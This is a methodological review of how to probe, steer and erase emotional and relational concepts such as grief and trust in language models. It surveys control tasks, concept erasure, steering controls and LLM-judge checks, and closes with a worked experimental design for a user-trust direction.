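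A target's specificity may matter more than whether it is social. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with difference of means scored 2.51, 2.64 and 2.79 out of 4, respectively, for broad targets. The scores fell to 0.07, 0.00 and 0.41 when the target was an exact expression, such as including the word "hooray". Prompting still scored between 1.89 and 3.00 on these exact targets. Fan and colleagues also had least success with surface features such as emojis and capital letters, and more with personas and ways of conducting a conversation.

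The reliability of steering varies widely even among social behaviours. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two older chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personas and attitudes, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. In several sets, steering moved nearly half of the answers in the wrong direction. The sets that worked well in one model tended to work well in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so the data accounted for much of the variation. The answer format accounted for part of it, since some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "A" and others when it was "B", although the training data balanced the two.

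One cause of unreliable steering is inconsistency within the training data. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) examined 36 sets from the same collection and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may represent none of them well. This is a particular risk for targets such as deference, whose examples may mix several relationships. Steering was also more reliable when the two classes overlapped less along the steering direction. Bas and Novak found no such link, with a correlation of −0.05, but they measured only the gap between the classes, while Braun also accounted for the spread within each class.

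Most of these comparisons fix the layer, the strength or both. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that a low score may then mean that the concept is hard to steer or that the setting is wrong for it. In Bajwa and Poesio's study, for example, steering all three behaviours at layers 11 to 15, the best block for deception, would have missed the best block for the other two.

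## Which controls separate the variable from its correlates

A probe for trust may be detecting politeness, and a vector for trust may change a model's answers only by making it more agreeable. Each control below rules out one alternative explanation but leaves others open, so researchers need several. The controls that take the least work use only the texts and the probe. If a direction fails those, a later steering effect will be hard to interpret.

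### Controls on the texts

1. Cross the target with each known correlate, as in the earlier example of grief and funerals. This excludes a probe that detects only the correlate. It doesn't help with correlates that nobody has thought of, or with those that belong to the concept, such as the unpleasantness of grief.
2. Hold out whole topics, and test on texts by a different person or language model. This excludes a probe that has learned particular topics or one writer's habits, but not habits that all the writers share. Splitting by item is not enough. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how models play trust games, set its steering strength on half of its prompts and measured the effect on the other half, but 12 of the 36 prompts in the second half repeated text from the first half exactly.
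3. Remove keywords, as Keeman did with the vignettes. This excludes a probe that detects only emotion words, but not one that relies on associated words such as "urn".
4. Train a text-only classifier, and another on static word vectors, with the same split. If they match the probe, its score doesn't show that the model has worked anything out from context. A probe that beats them has used context, but context can reveal correlates too, such as how much is at stake.

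Varying the target independently of its correlates matters most for relational targets, because their correlates are common. Yeo and colleagues used accounts from real consumers, so they could not vary trustworthiness while holding fairness, certainty and joy fixed.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this on ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

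| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorising words. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

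An emotion label applies to a whole text, so there is no single word to attach a random label to. The controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning, suggest how to adapt the method. The study trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

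For an emotion probe, topic could take the place of position. Suppose half the texts are about funerals and half about holidays, and that 90% of the funeral texts and 10% of the holiday texts express grief. If a researcher shuffles the labels within each topic, a probe that detects only the topic still reaches an AUROC of

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

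A grief probe that scores 0.96 on the real labels therefore has a selectivity of only 0.06.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target. Shuffling the labels also breaks their link to every correlate that varies within a topic. If mourners in the funeral texts usually cry, a probe that detects crying will be selective too. Low selectivity isn't conclusive either. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe got 74% of random tags right and so looked unselective, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study questions whether random labels measure only the probe's capacity. If activations encode which word they belong to, success on random tags partly reflects the activations.

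### Erasing the variable

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by removing a property and checking whether the model got worse at its ordinary task. The model was BERT, an older one, and the task was to predict each word of a text from its activations. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier for it, projected out the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until no new classifier could beat guessing the most common label.

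| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Words predicted, nothing removed | Property removed | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% (13%) | 94% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 94% | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% | 94% |

A probe can accurately detect where phrases start from BERT's activations, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property hurt performance (rank correlation of about 0.09).

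The random directions in the last column rule out the possibility that any equally large removal would do the same damage. Elazar and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave BERT back the correct label for the removed property and retrained its output stage. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. Performance recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for a word's grammatical role, so removing grammatical role must have removed other information too.

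Repeatedly removing directions can erase almost all the information in a vector. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and found that, for two of three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the real ones. For those two, the method removed 765 and 779 directions from vectors with only 768 entries, so very little could have been left in either case. Projecting out differences of means removed only one direction per class. Removing the 45 part-of-speech classes this way lowered word prediction accuracy to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%.

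For two classes, the projection is

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

where $v$ is the difference of means. *LEACE* (2023), whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure, proves why this works. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation, and removing $v$ makes the two averages equal. Removing a logistic regression direction may not. In the earlier example with truth and formality, the averages differ by (2, 0) and logistic regression finds (1, −1). Projecting out (1, −1) leaves a difference of (1, 1), so a new classifier could still detect truth.

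The LEACE method itself changes the activations as little as possible. For two classes its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot v}\,v$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $w$ is the linear discriminant direction. The method uses $w$, which detects the property best, to decide how much to remove, and then removes it along $v$. Suppose $\mu$ is zero and a true, formal statement has the activation (1, 0) + (3, 3) = (4, 3). Ordinary projection gives (0, 3), which removes truth but also distorts formality. With $w = (1, -1)$, LEACE gives (3, 3), so formality is intact.

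The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the layer where the erasure happens. Later layers can rebuild an erased property. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. LEACE therefore comes with a procedure for erasing a concept at every layer.

### Why erasure is risky for emotions

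Erasing a correlate also removes whatever it shares with the target. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) points out that if their directions have cosine $\rho$, projecting out one leaves only $1 - \rho^2$ of the squared length of the other. If grief and unpleasantness had a cosine of 0.8, removing unpleasantness would leave 36% of the squared length of the grief direction. In the paper's small test network, two features pointed in opposite directions. The erasure method LEACE made one of them undetectable to a linear classifier but more than doubled the error in reconstructing the other.

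Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, identify a related problem in methods that remove whatever a trained probe uses. They prove that a probe can rely on correlates even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. Training favours a wide gap between the classes, so a correlate that widens the gap for the hardest examples gets some weight. In their experiments, removal damaged classifiers that had never used the concept, so an amnesic test would have wrongly indicated that they did.

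Newer methods are designed to limit this damage. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a method that retains information needed for a chosen task, and *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) presents one that keeps edited activations close to those that natural text produces. These methods may help with incidental correlates of grief, such as funerals. When a correlate is part of the concept, holding it constant is safer, for example by comparing grief with equally unpleasant fear.

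### Controls on steering

Steering experiments need random directions of the same length as controls, preferably dozens of them, because the strongest of the 50 that Khan and colleagues tried had more effect than their raw valence direction. Random directions help rule out general disruption, but they may be too weak a control because activations vary mostly along a few directions, which a random direction largely misses. A stricter control would be a direction made by shuffling the labels on the original texts, computing the difference of means between the shuffled groups and scaling it to the same length. That direction reflects how real texts vary but has no link to the target. For ablation, matching the energy of the change serves a similar purpose.

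Neither comparison rules out that a related concept explains the effect. A researcher should therefore also steer with directions for the concepts closest to the target, computed from the same kind of text. The cosines that Debnath and colleagues measured can help to choose these concepts. Confidence and competence, for example, would test a trust direction much more strictly than benevolence would. *Social Priors* made no such comparison. It found that steering Qwen3-32B along emotion directions changed how much the model transferred in trust games, and that stronger steering had a larger effect. But the study had checked the directions only on emotional text, and it states that this does not show that the effect is specific to an emotion. Even if the target direction outperforms those for the closest concepts tested, an untested direction may outperform it.

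*Off-target measures* test for changes other than the intended one. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* applied 11 of them, including maths, coding and medical questions, to models trained to be warm. It also trained a neutral version on the same 15,870 conversations without the warm rewriting. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neutral version's maths score fell from 0.39 to 0.25, while the warm version scored 0.41. On counselling questions, the warm version rose from 3.47 to 4.28 and the neutral one fell to 3.25. Warmth therefore explains the better counselling scores but not the drop in maths. Without a neutral version, researchers who saw models lose accuracy after warm training could easily blame the tone. Warmth did do some harm on trivia, where the warm version scored 0.60 and the neutral one 0.64.

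Experiments should measure both the model's judgement and its behaviour, since Bajwa and Poesio found that the two can move in opposite directions. Steering only on fixed text, as Berg and Kaiser did, also rules out the possibility that steering directly makes certain words more likely.

### Checking the scorer

All of these controls depend on the scores. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) looked for features in two open models that make the output express a particular emotion. Five language models each chose one of 12 emotions for each steered text, and an emotion won if at least three chose it. A feature passed if its emotion won in at least four of seven texts and no other emotion won more than once.

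One feature chosen as a random control made Llama write incoherently, and the judges labelled six of the seven texts "confusion". Under the study's rule, this feature would have passed as a feature for confusion. A larger panel would not have helped, since the judges made the same mistake. They also had to name an emotion, so they could not report that a text made no sense. Researchers can avoid this by adding an "unreadable" option, scoring coherence separately and mixing in texts steered along random directions. The wording of the question also matters. Of 25 other outputs checked for personal, lyrical writing, one passed a strict criterion and nine passed a lenient one.

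The next step is to compare the judge with people. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts, a group of crowdworkers and several language models rated 200 supportive conversations on 21 aspects of empathy. Median agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and a language model. Crowdworkers were less reliable. It would be unreasonable to require a judge to reach 0.9 agreement with experts when they reach only 0.58 with one another.

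Experts agreed well on whether a reply explores the other person's experience (0.76) but poorly on whether it conveys understanding (0.29). Ha and colleagues' two scorers also disagreed widely about interpretation. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each item and treat effects on vague items with caution.

An LLM judge's scores can also bunch at the top of the scale, which hides differences between replies. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, an LLM judge gave GPT's replies 5 out of 5 for general empathy, but crowdworkers did not confirm its near-perfect scores. Comparing replies in pairs avoids this ceiling. Lasnier and colleagues asked their judge which of two replies showed more trust, then asked again with the order reversed, which cancels any preference for the reply that comes first. They also compared the judge's verdicts with human judgments.

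These checks mostly use ordinary text, but steered text can be strange, so people should rate a sample of the steered outputs at every steering strength without knowing which direction produced them.

### A worked design for trust

Suppose a researcher asks whether a model represents how much its user trusts it, and whether this changes its answers. Lasnier and colleagues did the closest work, but they studied the assistant's trust in the user. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important. When the user trusts the model, the user becomes vulnerable by using an answer without checking it.

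Each conversation contains one setting of every factor in the table and ends with the same question from the user, "What is 15% of 240?"

| Factor | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I'll use whatever figure you give me without checking it." | "I'll check whatever figure you give me before I use it." |
| Who trusts whom | The user writes that sentence | The assistant writes it, in an earlier turn |
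| Politeness | "Could you please help me with this?" | "Just get this done." |
| Mood | The user mentions a lovely morning | The user mentions a wretched morning |
| User's claim | "I make it 36." (correct) | "I make it 35." (wrong) |

Five factors with two settings each give $2^5 = 32$ cells. Each of 40 sums appears in every cell, for a total of 1,280 conversations. The researcher trains a probe on the 16 cells in which the user writes the trust sentence, using 30 of the sums (480 conversations), and tests it on all 32 cells with the other 10 sums (320 conversations). The activations come from the final question, which is worded identically in every cell for a given sum.

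Each factor's effect is the average score at one setting minus the average at the other. For trust, the researcher calculates the effect separately for the user's sentence and the assistant's.

| What the direction represents | Trust, user's sentence | Trust, assistant's sentence | Politeness | Mood | Correct claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's trust in the assistant | Large | Small | Small | Small | Small |
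| Trust or checking as a topic | Large | Equally large | Small | Small | Small |
| A pleasant tone | Small | Small | Large | Large | Small |
| Whether the user is right | Small | Small | Small | Small | Large |

Real directions will probably mix the user's trust with trust expressed by either party. If trust raises the score by 2.4 when the user writes the sentence and by 1.6 when the assistant does, only 0.8 of the 2.4, or a third, depends on the user being the one who trusts. Some effect when the assistant writes the sentence would be reasonable, because trust is often mutual and a model may infer one side's trust from the other's.

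The trust sentences mention checking, so the test should include signs of trust that don't mention it, such as a user who hands over their bank statements. It should also include a user who has no time to check but expects the answer to be wrong. This user relies on the assistant without trusting it, so a high score for this user would mean that the direction represents reliance.

For the second half of the question, the researcher first compares the model's unsteered answers to trusting and distrustful users. If they don't differ, steering can't be reproducing something the model normally does. Suppose the model advises 50% of trusting users to check the figure, because nobody else will catch an error, and 30% of distrustful users. Steering the distrustful conversations towards trust should then raise the 30% rate. If the rate reaches 45%, steering has closed (45 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 75% of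 the gap.

The researcher steers only on the final question, using directions of equal length for the user's trust, the assistant's trust, politeness, mood and agreement, along with random directions and directions derived from shuffled labels. To measure judgement, they ask the model whether this user will check the answer. To measure behaviour, they count how often the model recommends checking and how often its sum is right. Scoring the sums requires no LLM judge, but some sums should be hard enough that the model makes mistakes without steering, because otherwise accuracy on the correct claims would already be at its maximum.

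The results would support an effect of trust if the user-trust direction moved both the judgement and the advice towards the unsteered pattern, while the other directions did not. Erasing it should also shrink the gap between trusting and distrustful users, but not the effects of politeness or mood. Other patterns would point to a correlate:

- If the model accepts 35 more often and also gives 36 more often when the user says 36, it has become more agreeable. Genuine agreement serves as the control here.
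- If it makes more mistakes whether the user is right or wrong, steering has damaged its arithmetic.
- If the direction for the assistant's trust works equally well, the effect comes from trust as a topic.
- If the judgement changes but the answers don't, the model may represent the user's trust without using it for these questions.

### Which controls need changing

| Control | Main rival it excludes | Status for emotions and relationships |
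|---|---|---|
| Held-out topics | Topic | Standard for factual work |
| Text-only and word-vector classifiers | Word associations | Standard for factual work |
| Random directions of equal length | General disruption | Standard for factual work |
| Crossed data | Known correlates | Needs adaptation: some correlates are part of the concept |
| Control tasks | Memorisation | Needs adaptation: random labels by topic, not by word |
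| Erasure | Information the model doesn't use | Needs adaptation: hold shared parts constant |
| Directions for the nearest rivals | A related concept | Needs adaptation: more and closer rivals |
| Off-target measures | Wider changes in behaviour | Needs adaptation: include tone and genuine agreement |
| Keyword removal | Emotion words | New |
| Role swaps | Trust or emotion as a topic | New |
| Separate measures of judgement and behaviour | A changed verdict without changed conduct | New |
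| Judges checked on steered and random outputs | Incoherence scored as emotion | New |
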